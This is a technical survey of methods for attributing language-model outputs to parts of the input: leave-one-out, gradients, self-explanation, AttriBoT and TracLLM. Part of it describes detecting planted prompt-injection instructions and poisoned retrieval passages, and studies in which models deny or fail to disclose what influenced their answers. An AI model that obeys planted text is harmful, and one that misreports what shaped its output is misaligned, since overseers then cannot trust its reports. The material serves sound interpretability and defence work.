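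### Text similarity

A similarity score compares each unit with the answer. An embedding model, which is usually small and cheap, turns both texts into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

This method uses only the text and doesn't run the model being explained, so it would give the same scores for any model that wrote the same answer.

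Similarity works best when an answer repeats or paraphrases its source, and it works badly when the answer is a label. "I need my refund urgently" resembles the answer "urgent" more than "The heater gives off smoke" does, even if the model ignored the sentence about the refund. Similarity scores instructions just as badly, since "Answer with one word" has almost nothing in common with the word that follows.

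*PLEX* (Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva, 2025) measures similarity inside the model by comparing each word's vector in BERT with the vector BERT uses to represent the whole sentence. This similarity correlated with LIME and SHAP scores, but not well enough to replace them. *PLEX* therefore trains a small network to predict those scores from the vectors, using about 400 sentences per class, and reached roughly 92% agreement. The trained network needs no altered inputs. But because it learned from LIME and SHAP, it will tend to repeat their mistakes, and it needs new training for every classification task.

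The table compares the costs for one answer to the heater complaint.

| Method | Access needed | Cost in model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | Text only | 0, plus a small embedding model |
| Attention weights | Model internals | 1 |
| Self-explanation | Text only | 1 |
| Gradient times vector | Model weights | About 3 |
| Leave-one-out, mixed split | Probabilities | 79 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 points | Model weights | About 150 |

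### Tracing prompt paragraphs through internal features

Gradients can also link parts of the input to patterns inside the network. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's internal vectors as combinations of "features". Another language model reads texts that strongly activate a feature and writes a description of it, such as "Jailbreak prompts attempting to override AI safety rules". Ordinary sparse autoencoders find features for every token, which becomes unmanageable in a long text. Der and colleagues first average the vectors over a whole paragraph or message, so that each paragraph or message has a single set of at most 128 features per layer.

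They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with an invented system prompt of 12 paragraphs. Each of eight questions targeted one paragraph. For each question, they used gradients to estimate the target paragraph's share of the system prompt's influence on the output, then compared it with the same paragraph's share for a neutral request.

| Question | Target paragraph | Share, neutral request | Increase |
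|---|---|---|---|
| What's your name and who created you? | Name and maker | 20.2% | +1.8 points |
| A message expressing hopelessness | Give a crisis line's number | 6.2% | +1.0 |
| What is 347 multiplied by 28? | Show the working in maths | 6.2% | +0.8 |
| Which fish live near coral reefs? | Expertise in marine biology | 13.8% | +0.3 |

The target's share rose for all eight questions, but by no more than 1.9 points with any of the three types of autoencoder tested. The shares are hard to use as a ranking, because the relevant paragraph stands out only in comparison with a neutral request. The paragraph about maths gets only 7.0% on the maths question. The paragraph with the assistant's name gets 20.2% even on the neutral request, so it probably ranks higher on the maths question.

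Der and colleagues didn't check these shares by removing paragraphs, which would have taken only 13 runs per question. Instead, they checked the gradient estimates by increasing one feature's value and measuring the change in another. Among the strongest links, the estimates almost always had the right sign, but they were less accurate about the size of the change in longer conversations. Deleting a paragraph is probably a much larger change than increasing one feature's value, and gradients are most accurate for small changes.

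The advantage of tracing features is that it can suggest *how* a part of the input led to the output. In a 14-message conversation that ended in repetitive nonsense, Der and colleagues traced the output back through a feature for jailbreak attempts to earlier messages about nuclear weapons and AI safety. But the explanation depends on which features are available. With an ordinary autoencoder, the same search led to features for "chemical compound names" and "JSON". Removing the earlier messages would be a good way to test either explanation.

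### Asking the model

A self-explanation is the easiest explanation to obtain and read, because it needs one request and is in plain language. That request should be separate and come after the answer is saved.

Huang and colleagues had ChatGPT score the words of film reviews from −1 to 1. The scores differed greatly from those of leave-one-out and LIME, but did about as well on tests of faithfulness. This is weak evidence in their favor, because the tests barely distinguished the methods. ChatGPT gave its confidence as a round number, such as 1.000, which often stayed the same when a word was removed. One of the prompts also defined the scores by sentiment, and a word can be positive without having affected the classification.

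Three studies from 2026 compare models' self-explanations with the effects of actually removing text. Removal is an imperfect standard because it can miss redundant evidence, but it shows whether a model correctly predicted its own behaviour.

### Choosing the most important part of a prompt

One of the tests in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, August 2026) closely resembles leave-one-out. A helper model splits a prompt into three components. The researchers remove each in turn and record how often the answer changes, then ask the model being tested which removal would change its answer most.

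One prompt asked how many hours two people need for a 360-piece puzzle if one places 4 pieces a minute and the other 2. It also told the model to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested. Claude Opus 4.7 ignored that instruction and gave the correct answer, 1 hour, all five times.

| Component removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Puzzle size and working speeds | 1 of 5 |
| The request for an answer in hours | 5 of 5 |
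| The instruction to give a smaller number | 0 of 5 |

When asked which component mattered most, the model chose the instruction to give a smaller number. Its stated reason was that this instruction would push its answer below 1, but the model had never followed the instruction. Someone who read only the prompt might make the same mistake.

Six leading models averaged 0.812 on this task, and the average stayed between 0.787 and 0.820 when the question was reworded. However, the scoring counts ties as correct. Zeng and colleagues ran each version of a prompt once by default, so if no removal changed the answer, all three components tied and any choice counted as correct. If that happened with 60% of prompts, for example, random guessing would score about 0.73.

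Zeng and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of a rule that always gives the most common answer. Across their nine tasks, the best of 18 models beat such simple rules by only 0.147 on a scale with a maximum of 1. This figure is only a rough guide to the three-component test, because the other tasks include predicting whether an edit would change the answer and how often a feature would appear in it.

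Training improved the average for three open models, but it didn't reliably make a model the best predictor of its own behaviour. On one task, a trained Qwen model predicted a Llama model's behaviour better than the trained Llama model did. Successful self-explanations may therefore rely mostly on general knowledge of how language models behave. If so, an analyst who wants a guess about a weak model would do better to ask a stronger one.

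### Admitting that a suggestion changed the answer

*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether models disclose what their answers depend on. A user asks a question and suggests an answer, and the model must end its reply with a line naming any information it relied on. The researchers then ask the same question four times without the suggestion. A suggestion counts as influential if the model adopted it but gave the suggested answer in at most one of the four repeats. It counts as non-influential if the model didn't adopt it, or if the model gave that answer in at least three of the repeats.

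Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates: how often the model credits influential suggestions, and how often it correctly leaves out the others. Guessing scores 0.50. These are results on 1,708 questions:

| Model | Influential suggestions credited | Other suggestions credited | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
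| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 6% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 68% | 10% | 0.79 |

GPT-5.5 did best of the eleven leading models. Most rarely credited a suggestion, while GPT-5 mini credited suggestions almost regardless of their effect.

To train the open models, Zhou and colleagues took each model's own replies and rewrote only the last line to match the result of the removal test. On a smaller test set, this raised four models' scores from between 0.49 and 0.80 to between 0.85 and 0.90. Some of that is easy to achieve, since crediting every suggestion that matches the answer scores 0.76 to 0.89. Cases where the answer and the suggestion agree are harder, because the model might have given that answer anyway. On these, the three main models scored 0.74 to 0.82 after training.

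The training barely improved Qwen3-8B's score on notes in the system prompt, from 0.62 to 0.63. Adding the system prompt to the list of things to mention raised the score only to 0.66, and the model still credited just over a third of the influential notes. When a note stated an answer as plain context, the model adopted wrong answers almost every time but credited the note in only 2% of influential cases.

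This is a serious weakness for anyone who wants to explain a prompt's effect. The results may not carry over exactly to a shop's prompt, though, because it contains rules and the notes contained answers. The training data also had no system-prompt notes, and Zhou and colleagues haven't tested whether adding some would fix the problem.

Their study also shows that removal is hard to beat. Asking the question once more without the suggestion reproduced their labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97. This figure is slightly inflated because the extra answer was one of the four used to determine each label, but it is still well above the accuracy of any self-explanation.

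### Words that the model calls irrelevant

In November 2026, Jiang and colleagues found that models often deny that a word influenced their prediction when it did. They asked four models about earlier words in their reasoning whose removal had changed the next predicted word, as removing the "and" changed "complete" to "significant". On three datasets, the two Qwen models wrongly said that removing the word would change nothing in 31 to 80% of cases, and the two Gemma models in 11 to 46%.

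They repeated the test with words in the prompt whose removal changed the average log-probability of the response by at least 0.1 per token. The models labeled 9 to 68% of these words irrelevant. The error rate was usually lower for words with larger effects. For Qwen-3.5-4B on one dataset, it dropped from 68% to 29% when the threshold rose to 0.5, although only 17 words remained.

The wording of the second question probably inflated the errors. The model was told that words such as "the" and "and" are almost always filler, and was asked whether the response used the word's value or meaning. A model can correctly answer "no" even though deleting the word would change the response's phrasing.

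These verdicts still contain useful information about which words *should* matter. When Jiang and colleagues blanked the most influential word that Qwen-3.5-4B had called irrelevant, its accuracy on maths problems rose from 72.3% to 81.2%. Blanking the most influential word it had called necessary left accuracy at 71.7%. Using GPT-5.6's verdicts to choose the irrelevant word gave slightly higher accuracy (82.7%), which again suggests that the model has no special access to its own workings. A disagreement between leave-one-out and a self-explanation can therefore point to a word that affects the answer but shouldn't.

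A method that needs fewer runs may not save a proportional amount of time. On one GPU, Qwen-3.5-4B took 3.4 seconds to answer a maths problem. Scoring every word of the prompt by leave-one-out took only another 1.9 seconds, because the computer could process the altered prompts together. The questions about relevance took 0.3 seconds.

### When a shortlist is good enough

A method that takes little compute can be useful even if it ranks units incorrectly, because it can shortlist units for leave-one-out to score. The shortlist should be generous, since an important unit missing from it never gets a score, while each irrelevant unit on it adds just one run.

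For the heater complaint, the shop could score all eight prompt sentences and shortlist 20 of the 70 terms, which takes 29 runs instead of 79. This saving is hardly worth the trouble when probabilities are available. It matters more when a service returns only text and each version needs 62 answers, because the total falls from 4,898 runs to 1,798. With 15 sentences and available probabilities, a shortlist is unnecessary.

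The right method depends on the access and the task:

- Gradients suit long documents and open models.
- Attention is also an option for open models, after dropping punctuation and special tokens. Given the results on maths problems, it needs a longer list.
- Similarity suits answers that restate a passage, and is a poor choice for labels and instructions.
- Self-explanation suits the content terms of a document. Asking for the 20 most relevant terms is safer than asking for the single most important one. Negations and other small words need a separate check, because models often dismiss them.

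None of these methods is reliable enough to decide which prompt instructions to leave unscored. A prompt usually has few sentences, so scoring them all is safer.

Before relying on a shortlist, the shop can run full leave-one-out on ten complaints and check whether each complaint's shortlist contains its five highest-scoring terms. If not, it can lengthen the lists or change the method. Testing a few unlisted terms in a single complaint is a much weaker check, because if five of the 50 unlisted terms mattered, a random sample of ten would miss all five about 31% of the time.

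## Computing leave-one-out scores with fewer or cheaper model runs

A shortlist relies on another method to pick the units worth scoring. Liu and colleagues built AttriBoT to speed up leave-one-out attribution itself. It reuses stored computation, scores paragraphs before sentences, and replaces the model with a smaller one. The original model can then rescore the units that the smaller model ranks highest. Together, these techniques made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster for a model with 70 billion parameters.

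A run takes about 2 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens) arithmetic operations. Exact scoring of *n* sentences takes *n* runs, each on *n* − 1 sentences, so doubling the document's length roughly quadruples the computation. In the table, *T* is the number of tokens per sentence, *P* the number of parameters in the large model and *P′* the number in the proxy model. *H* is the number of sentences per paragraph, β the share of paragraphs that go on to the second stage, and α the share of sentences that the large model rescores. The last column is for 100 sentences in 10 paragraphs, a 70B model and an 8B proxy, with two paragraphs or ten sentences going on to the second stage.

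| Technique | Operations | Speed-up | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact leave-one-out | 2*PTn*(*n* − 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Reusing computation | *PTn*(*n* − 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Paragraphs first | 2*PTn*[(β² + 1/*H*)*n* − β − 1] | *H*(*n* − 1) / [(β²*H* + 1)*n* − β*H* − *H*] | 7.7 |
| Proxy model | 2*P′Tn*(*n* − 1) | *P* / *P′* | 8.75 |
| Proxy, then rescoring | 2*PTn*[(α² + *P′*/*P*)*n* − α − *P′*/*P*] | *P*(*n* − 1) / [(α²*P* + *P′*)*n* − α*P* − *P′*] | 8.1 |

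The formulas leave out the prompt and the answer, which are short compared with a long document. They also leave out the run on the full input, because the model computes the answer's probability while writing it.

### Reusing computation for the text before the gap

The vectors that a language model computes for a token don't depend on later text. Removing sentence 60 doesn't change the vectors for sentences 1 to 59, so a program can store those once and recompute only the vectors for the sentences after it.

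On average, this skips half of the document, but Liu and colleagues measured a speed-up of about 1.6 times rather than 2. The question and answer probably explain part of the difference, because they come after the document and every run has to process them again. The scores stay the same apart from rounding errors.

The order of the prompt and the document matters a lot when the prompt is long. Suppose the shop scores the seven sentences of the 150-word heater complaint using a 160-word prompt.

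| Order of the input | Words to process in seven runs | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Either order, without reuse | 2,020 | 1 |
| Complaint first, prompt last | 1,570 | 1.3 |
| Prompt first, complaint last | 450 | 4.5 |

If the prompt comes first, all seven runs can reuse its stored vectors, and so can the runs for the next complaint. For the runs that delete the prompt's eight sentences, it is better to put the complaint first, because they then process 560 words instead of 1,760. Deleting a term that occurs more than once also allows less reuse than deleting a sentence, because the stored vectors are valid only up to the first deletion.

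The shop shouldn't reorder an existing input just to save computation. A different order can change the model's answer, and the scores would then describe an input the shop doesn't use.

### Scoring paragraphs before sentences

With 100 sentences in 10 equal paragraphs, the search works as follows:

1. Remove each paragraph in turn. This takes 10 runs on 90 sentences each, or 900 sentences in total.
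2. Keep the two paragraphs with the highest scores and delete the other eight.
3. Remove each of the remaining 20 sentences in turn. This takes 20 runs on 19 sentences each, or 380 sentences.

The search processes 1,280 sentences, while exact scoring processes 9,900, so the search is about 7.7 times faster. Part of the speed-up comes from reducing the number of runs from 100 to 30, and the rest comes from the short text in the last step. The sentence scores also need a new baseline, which takes one run on the intact 20 sentences and lowers the speed-up to 7.6.

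With eight paragraphs deleted, each sentence's score measures its effect in a much shorter document rather than the full one. Keeping all the paragraphs would give exact scores for the 20 sentences, but the speed-up would be only 3.4x.

The search relies on important sentences giving their paragraphs high scores. Liu and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 70B on HotpotQA and found a correlation of .97 between a paragraph's score and the sum of its sentences' scores. This is much stronger than the agreement between words and phrases in the idiom about the journey, probably because sentences depend on each other less than the words of an idiom do. But a few very large scores can produce a high correlation on their own, so the result is weak evidence about paragraphs with small scores. The search can also drop a paragraph whose sentences have opposite effects, even though exact scoring would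 have found those sentences.

For questions that depend on a small part of the text, Liu and colleagues recommend keeping three to five paragraphs or sentences. For text without paragraphs, they suggest groups of about ten sentences.

### Using a smaller model

As in RoPE-LIME, the proxy model only scores an answer that the large model has already written. On HotpotQA, sentence scores from an 8B Llama model correlated at .94 with those from the 70B model. Scores from a 1B model, which needs one seventieth of the computation, correlated at .88.

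These are equivalent to r² values of .88 and .77, well above the median of .489 that Chlenski and colleagues found for pairs of models from the same family on true-or-false questions. A proxy that agrees with the large model on one task may therefore not agree with it on another, so it makes sense to compare the two on a few inputs first.

Liu and colleagues found that proxies from another model family also worked, but somewhat less well. They used Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B as proxies for Llama 70B, and Mistral 7B and Llama 8B as proxies for Qwen 72B.

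*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) found that proxy models that behaved more like the original model did not consistently give better attributions for the actions of AI agents. Two Granite models reproduced the recorded actions much less often than Qwen3.5-9B did, but the paper's own attribution method ranked the relevant sources higher when it used the Granite models. Leave-one-out scores also didn't consistently improve when the proxy reproduced more of the recorded actions. However, the test compared the rankings with sources that annotators had marked, so a proxy could do well by finding good evidence that the original model had not used.

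Rescoring corrects some of the proxy's errors. The proxy scores all 100 sentences, and the large model then rescores the top ten in a text that contains only those ten. This lowers the speed-up only slightly, from 8.75 to 8.1. Rescoring the ten sentences in the full document would lower it to 4.7 but give their exact scores.

If the proxy ranks a sentence too low, the large model never scores it. On HotpotQA, where a document has about 41 sentences, the 8B model's top ten included 85% of the sentences with unusually large scores under the 70B model. Missing 15% may be acceptable when summarizing many documents, but it's a lot when explaining a single decision.

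Liu and colleagues can combine these techniques and multiply the speed-ups, because each technique saves computation in a different way. In theory, reuse, the paragraph search and the 8B proxy would together make scoring the 100 sentences about 135 times faster (2 × 7.7 × 8.75), and a 1B proxy would raise that to about 1,080. In their experiments, the fastest combinations gave speed-ups of more than 300, and scoring an answer then took about a thirtieth as long as writing it.

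### AttriBoT against other methods

Liu and colleagues compared AttriBoT with four alternatives on about 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. Two of the datasets use Wikipedia, and the third uses research papers of around 4,000 tokens. The researchers checked whether each method ranked the units with unusually large exact scores highest, and measured its GPU time.

ContextCite needed orders of magnitude more computation to match AttriBoT's accuracy. Gradients, attention and text similarity were much faster than ContextCite, but AttriBoT was more accurate for the same GPU time. Some AttriBoT settings took less time than the small embedding model used for text similarity. The exception was attention in Qwen 72B, which was about 10 points more accurate than in the Llama model and beat AttriBoT with similar GPU time.

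This comparison is fair for choosing a fast substitute for leave-one-out. It is less fair to ContextCite, which estimates a sentence's effect when about half of the text is removed and would score lower even if its estimates were perfect. Liu and colleagues also compared rankings with the sentences people marked as evidence in HotpotQA. On this test, AttriBoT's accuracy was only 10% below that of exact leave-one-out, with a 300-fold speed-up. This result is reassuring for users who want to find evidence, although the test measures plausibility.

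### From sentences to phrases and words

Monteiro Paes and colleagues use a similar search in their framework, MExGen, but leave the whole document in place. In their experiments on summaries, MExGen scores every sentence, rescales the scores to lie between −1 and 1, and selects up to three sentences whose scores are far enough from zero (at least a third or a half for leave-one-out, depending on the model). It splits these into phrases of at most ten tokens and leaves the other sentences whole. For questions about short passages, it splits only the top sentence, into words.

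MExGen ranks sentences by how far their scores are from zero, so it also examines those that count strongly against the answer. AttriBoT would discard these sentences because it keeps the highest scores.

Leave-one-out needs few extra runs to score the phrases within a few sentences, because a sentence's score doesn't depend on how the program divides the rest of the text. If the program splits three of 100 sentences into four phrases each, it needs 12 more runs, one per phrase, and the other 97 scores still hold. C-LIME, a version of LIME that removes at most three units at once, fits all the scores together, so it has to fit them again after a split. At ten altered inputs per unit, it needs 1,000 runs for the original 100 sentences and another 1,090 for the 97 sentences and 12 phrases.

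Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured how much the output changed as they removed up to 20% of the tokens, starting with the top-ranked ones. C-LIME did better than leave-one-out in all five combinations of model and dataset, but leave-one-out achieved 86 to 98% of C-LIME's result with about a tenth as many model runs.

### When a fact appears in several paragraphs

Redundancy is a bigger danger in a coarse search than in exact scoring, because a low score can remove a paragraph from the search. For example, a hypothetical ten-paragraph manual gives the warranty length in paragraphs 2 and 8. A customer asks how long the warranty lasts, and the model answers "27 months".

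| Text removed | Probability of the answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | |
| Paragraph 2 (warranty) | 0.95 | +0.010 |
| Paragraph 8 (warranty) | 0.95 | +0.010 |
| Paragraph 5 (cleaning) | 0.93 | +0.032 |
| Paragraph 6 (delivery) | 0.94 | +0.021 |
| Paragraphs 2 and 8 | 0.02 | +3.871 |

A search that keeps two paragraphs would choose the ones on cleaning and delivery and discard both copies of the answer. The analyst would then get 20 sentence scores, none of them for a sentence about the warranty.

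The mistake shows up in the run on the shortened text, where the probability of "27 months" falls from 0.96 to about 0.02. The analyst can then restore discarded paragraphs until the answer is about as probable as before. If the analyst restores paragraph 2 but not paragraph 8, the warranty sentence gets a high score because its copy is gone, whereas exact leave-one-out on the full manual would have missed that sentence.

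Liu and colleagues recommend removing duplicates before scoring, which is easy only for identical passages.

IBM's *MExGen for Retrieval Augmented Generation* includes an example in which a real model was asked which state of the contiguous USA is the coldest. All five retrieved documents were about Alaska, which isn't part of the contiguous USA, and the model wrongly answered "Alaska". In the first pass, C-LIME gave the documents similar scores, from 0.34 to 0.48. After the program split the top two into sentences and scored everything again, the document that had ranked last rose from 0.34 to 0.81 and came first. The best single sentence scored only 0.47.

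Discarding the three lowest-scoring documents after the first pass would have removed the three with the highest final scores. MExGen avoided this because it kept them in the input. But the example doesn't apply directly to leave-one-out, because splitting two documents wouldn't have changed the leave-one-out scores of the other three. The model also answered "Alaska" without any documents, so its prior knowledge makes all of these scores harder to interpret.

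### Searching a long input by halves

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, developed a search for finding text that an attacker has planted in a long document. To find the five most influential of 200 passages, it works like this:

1. Divide the passages into eight groups of 25 and score each group as a single unit.
2. Keep the five groups with the highest scores and delete the rest.
3. Split each remaining group in half and score the halves.
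4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until each of the five groups is a single passage.

This takes six rounds and at most 58 group scores, and the text gets shorter in every round. Doubling the number of passages adds only one round. Any attribution method can supply the group scores. With leave-one-out, each score takes one model run, and each round takes one more run on the remaining text.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on two kinds of attack. In the first, the attacker inserted the same instruction five times into a long document. In the second, the attacker added five false passages per question to a database, and the model read 50 passages retrieved from it. Precision is the share of a method's top five passages that came from the attacker.

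| Method | Precision, long documents | Seconds | Precision, retrieved passages | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 | 0.89 | 144 |
| Keeping one passage at a time | 0.94 | 4 | 0.87 | 2 |
| ContextCite, 500 runs | 0.72 | 411 | 0.83 | 180 |
| Shapley values, 5 or 10 orders | 0.68 | 456 | 0.82 | 152 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 | 0.24 | 33 |
| Asking the model | 0.22 | 2 | 0.74 | 1 |
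| Gradients | 0.06 | 9 | 0.11 | 2 |

Leave-one-out did badly because any one of the planted texts was usually enough to produce the attacker's answer. The search alone doesn't fix this, so TracLLM runs the search separately with keep-only scores, leave-one-out scores and Shapley values, and gives each passage the highest of the three. For Shapley values, it also averages only the largest 20% of a group's contributions, because a group may matter only when certain other groups are already present.

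TracLLM was slower than plain leave-one-out in both tests, so its speed is an advantage only over Shapley values. On the long documents, Shapley values computed with 20 orders reached a precision of 0.95 but took 1,876 seconds.

In the table, keeping one passage at a time was about 100 times faster than TracLLM on the long documents and just as precise, but it fails when passages affect the output only in combination. Wang and colleagues planted one text containing Bob's favourite phrase, identified as such, and another containing an instruction to output that phrase. With GPT-4o-mini, keep-only scores identified 14% of these planted texts, compared with 95% for TracLLM.

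They also proved that the search with Shapley values finds every responsible text if the answer needs all of them, or if any one of them is enough, as long as the search keeps at least as many groups as there are responsible texts. The proof doesn't cover mixtures of the two, such as the complaint in which either an electric shock or smoke in a child's bedroom justifies "urgent".

### An algorithm whose cost doesn't grow with the input

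In 2026, Liaw and colleagues published an algorithm that estimates all the leave-one-out scores at once. It assigns each unit a number that can range from 0 (present) to 1 (removed).

Inside the model, the program multiplies the unit's share in every attention calculation by one minus the dial. At 1, the result is the same as deleting the unit while the other tokens keep their positions. If φ is the target and the other dials stay at 0, then

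φ(unit *i* removed) = φ(full input) + slope for unit *i* + second-order term + third-order term + …

One backward pass gives the slopes for all units. The slopes alone aren't enough, because turning a dial all the way to 1 is a large change. Higher-order terms correct for this, but there are *n*² second-order effects and *n*³ third-order ones, so calculating them directly would take far too long.

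The algorithm estimates the corrections by choosing a random amount for each dial and computing how the slopes change in that direction. Each calculation, called a sketch, contains information about every unit. For any one unit, the random effects of the others tend to cancel out over many sketches. The algorithm then does an ordinary removal run for each of the units with the least certain estimates.

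The guarantee depends on a condition called stability. For every order *r* and every positive number *B*,

size of all order-*r* effects ≤ α(*B*) / *B*ʳ

The size is the square root of the sum of the squared effects, and α must not grow with the length of the input. Stability makes higher-order effects shrink quickly, so the program can ignore all but the first few orders. It also limits the combined effects of all units, however many there are, so the units with very uncertain estimates are few enough for the algorithm to test directly. Stability is plausible when a few sentences decide the answer, but less so when the number of influential sentences grows with the document.

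For an error proportional to ε, the number of evaluations is at most a constant times

min{*n*, √log(1/ε) / ε}

Halving the permitted error slightly more than doubles the second quantity. Liaw and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, so no algorithm with the same kind of access can do better by more than a constant factor. Their proof uses targets with only second-order effects. The leave-one-out scores are then the diagonal entries of a matrix, and each evaluation gives only the product of that matrix with one or two vectors. An algorithm that uses the network's structure in another way might need fewer evaluations.

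The constants are large enough that, with ε = 1/16 and a 5% chance of failure, the settings in the proof require about 14,800 evaluations. For an input with fewer units than that, removing each unit in turn would take fewer runs. Each sketch also takes more computation than an ordinary run, because it includes a backward pass and higher derivatives. Any savings on ordinary documents would have to come from using far fewer sketches than the proof requires, in which case its guarantee would no longer apply.

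The experiment used far fewer model runs. Liaw and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B 12 short news items, only the seventh of which contained the answer, and asked what colour a new coating turns when heated. They tested the seventh item directly, then kept it in the input and estimated the scores of the other 11 from eight sketches, repeating this 128 times. The estimated sizes fell over the first four orders, as expected under stability. The estimates also varied less than those from an adaptation of an earlier sketching method, which in theory needs about log(*n*)/ε² evaluations.

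This is weak support for using the algorithm on real documents. Four orders can't show that a condition holds for every order, and the estimates no longer included the item that was easiest to identify. Liaw and colleagues describe the experiment as a minimal proof of concept and acknowledge that 12 ordinary runs may have been faster.

### What still works through a paid interface

A company that sells access to a model usually returns text and sometimes a few log-probabilities, but not gradients or stored vectors.

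| Technique | Through a paid interface |
|---|---|
| Reusing computation | Only if the provider does it, sometimes with a discount for repeated openings |
| Paragraphs before sentences, MExGen, TracLLM | Yes |
| Proxy model | Yes, on other hardware, but the scores describe the proxy |
| Proxy, then rescoring | Yes, with probabilities or repeated answers for the rescoring |
| Sketching | Only on an open proxy |

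An interface that returns only the most likely tokens may not be enough for log-probability scores. Monteiro Paes and colleagues note that removing an important part of the input can make the original answer so unlikely that its tokens drop off the list. This is less of a problem for a choice between two labels, since both are likely to stay on the list. If an interface does return the necessary log-probabilities, another option is the bandit method of Pan and colleagues, who report that it uses up to 30% fewer queries than existing methods.

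When a model returns text but no probabilities, a coarse search can compare answers instead. Wang and colleagues did this for GPT-4o-mini with their method, TracLLM, by measuring how many short word sequences each new answer shared with the original. TracLLM found 90% of the planted texts, about the same share as it found using probabilities from open models (82 to 88%).

Testing fewer versions of the input saves the most runs when each version needs many answers. If detecting an effect takes 62 answers per version, exact scoring of a 100-sentence document takes 6,262 runs. The paragraph search uses 32 versions, including the two intact texts, and takes 1,984 runs. If an open proxy model picks ten sentences for the paid model to test in the full document, the paid model needs 682 runs.

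## What people understand and use in these explanations

One argument for leave-one-out attribution is that its scores are easy to put into words. A developer at the shop can read the score for "smoke" as "without this word, the probability of 'urgent' would have been 50% instead of 80%". A Shapley value can't be stated this briefly, because it is an average over many altered inputs. In the complaint with an electric shock, smoke and a child's bedroom, the shock has a Shapley value of 4. A reader could easily take this to mean that the log-odds would fall by 4 points without the shock, but they wouldn't fall at all.

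LOO scores can lead readers to a different mistake. All three details in that complaint score zero, so a reader may conclude that none of them mattered. No published study appears to have tested which mistake is more common, and the evidence on related questions is mixed.

### How people divide credit

When people divide credit, their answers look more like Shapley values. In an experiment in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, participants read about three men who earned money based on the best score any of them achieved, then divided the money among them. Their answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, a method that passes scores backwards through a network.

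The experiment didn't include LOO, but it would probably have done badly. Suppose the men score 10, 8 and 0, and together earn £1 for each point of the best score. Without the best man they would have earned £8, so LOO gives him £2, gives the others nothing and leaves £8 of the £10 unassigned. The Shapley values are £6, £4 and £0.

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) reports a similar test, in which 34 people saw a small decision tree for the risk of a disease and divided the credit between a patient's fever and cough. The most common answer was an equal split, which is also what SHAP gives. If the risk rises only when a patient has both symptoms, LOO credits each symptom with the whole increase.

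Participants in both experiments had to divide a total, which is the problem Shapley values solve. Someone deciding whether to delete a rule from a prompt instead needs to know what changes without it, which LOO measures directly. The participants also worked out their own numbers for very simple models. They arrived at something like Shapley values, but this doesn't show that people can interpret a Shapley value printed by a program.

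### Misreading SHAP and LIME

Even data scientists often can't explain what the scores they are shown mean. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed 197. Each person had a tutorial and saw plots from either SHAP or a generalized additive model, which is simple enough to plot directly. The models used census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

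Only 5.6% of survey participants accurately described what the score axis represented in explanations of single predictions. Another 16.4% were partly right, 23.4% showed only a superficial understanding, such as repeating the axis title, and 54.6% didn't understand it. Participants often mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the labels in the data. These figures combine both tools, so they don't measure misreadings of SHAP alone. However, SHAP users did worse than users of the other tool when a question about the plots had a correct answer.

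Kaur and colleagues observed 11 people doing an exercise that contained six common problems, one of which was that a tenth of the high earners had their age falsely recorded as 38. Participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average, yet rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One noticed the odd effect of being 38 but accepted it because "the explanation clearly shows it".

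In the survey, some people saw plots with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features seemed the most important. They had less confidence in the model than people who saw the real plots, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how reasonable they found the explanations or how ready they thought the model was for use.

None of this proves that LOO would do better. Log-probability differences also need explaining, and a reader could just as easily mistake +0.470 for a prediction. Showing the prediction next to the score would make that mistake less likely.

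In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), eight SHAP users said that inconsistent scales had misled them and that they needed extra time to find the real contributions. SHAP drew long bars even when every feature contributed little. These eight users also got higher scores on one of the assignments, so the confusion may have slowed them down more than it reduced their accuracy.

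The LIME users' plots showed that a feature lowered the probability of the predicted class, but not which class became more likely instead. A LOO score for "urgent" doesn't show this either, and the lost probability may have gone to "routine" or to an answer in the wrong format.

### Explanations that people prefer

Most user studies of these tools for language models ask people what they like or find helpful, which can differ from what helps them. According to a review of earlier work in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people often feel they understand more than they can demonstrate, and explanations can make them rely more on an AI system whether or not the system is right.

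*MorphoSHAP* (2026) reports an image-recognition study with 43 participants. They chose its explanations as the best in 60.1% of trials, compared with 15.2% for Grad-CAM, an older method. But when they saw only the parts of an image that an explanation kept, they identified the object slightly more often with Grad-CAM (91.7%) than with MorphoSHAP (89.7%).

Boyle and colleagues tested whether people benefit from setting the size of the units themselves. Ten participants, four novices and six with machine learning experience, used CafGa to explain a model's answers on five types of task, including restaurant reviews, questions that need several facts, and prompts with faulty examples. The novices rated the tool lower for ease of use (3.0 against 5.0 on a scale of 1 to 7) but slightly higher for helping them understand the model (6.3 against 5.8).

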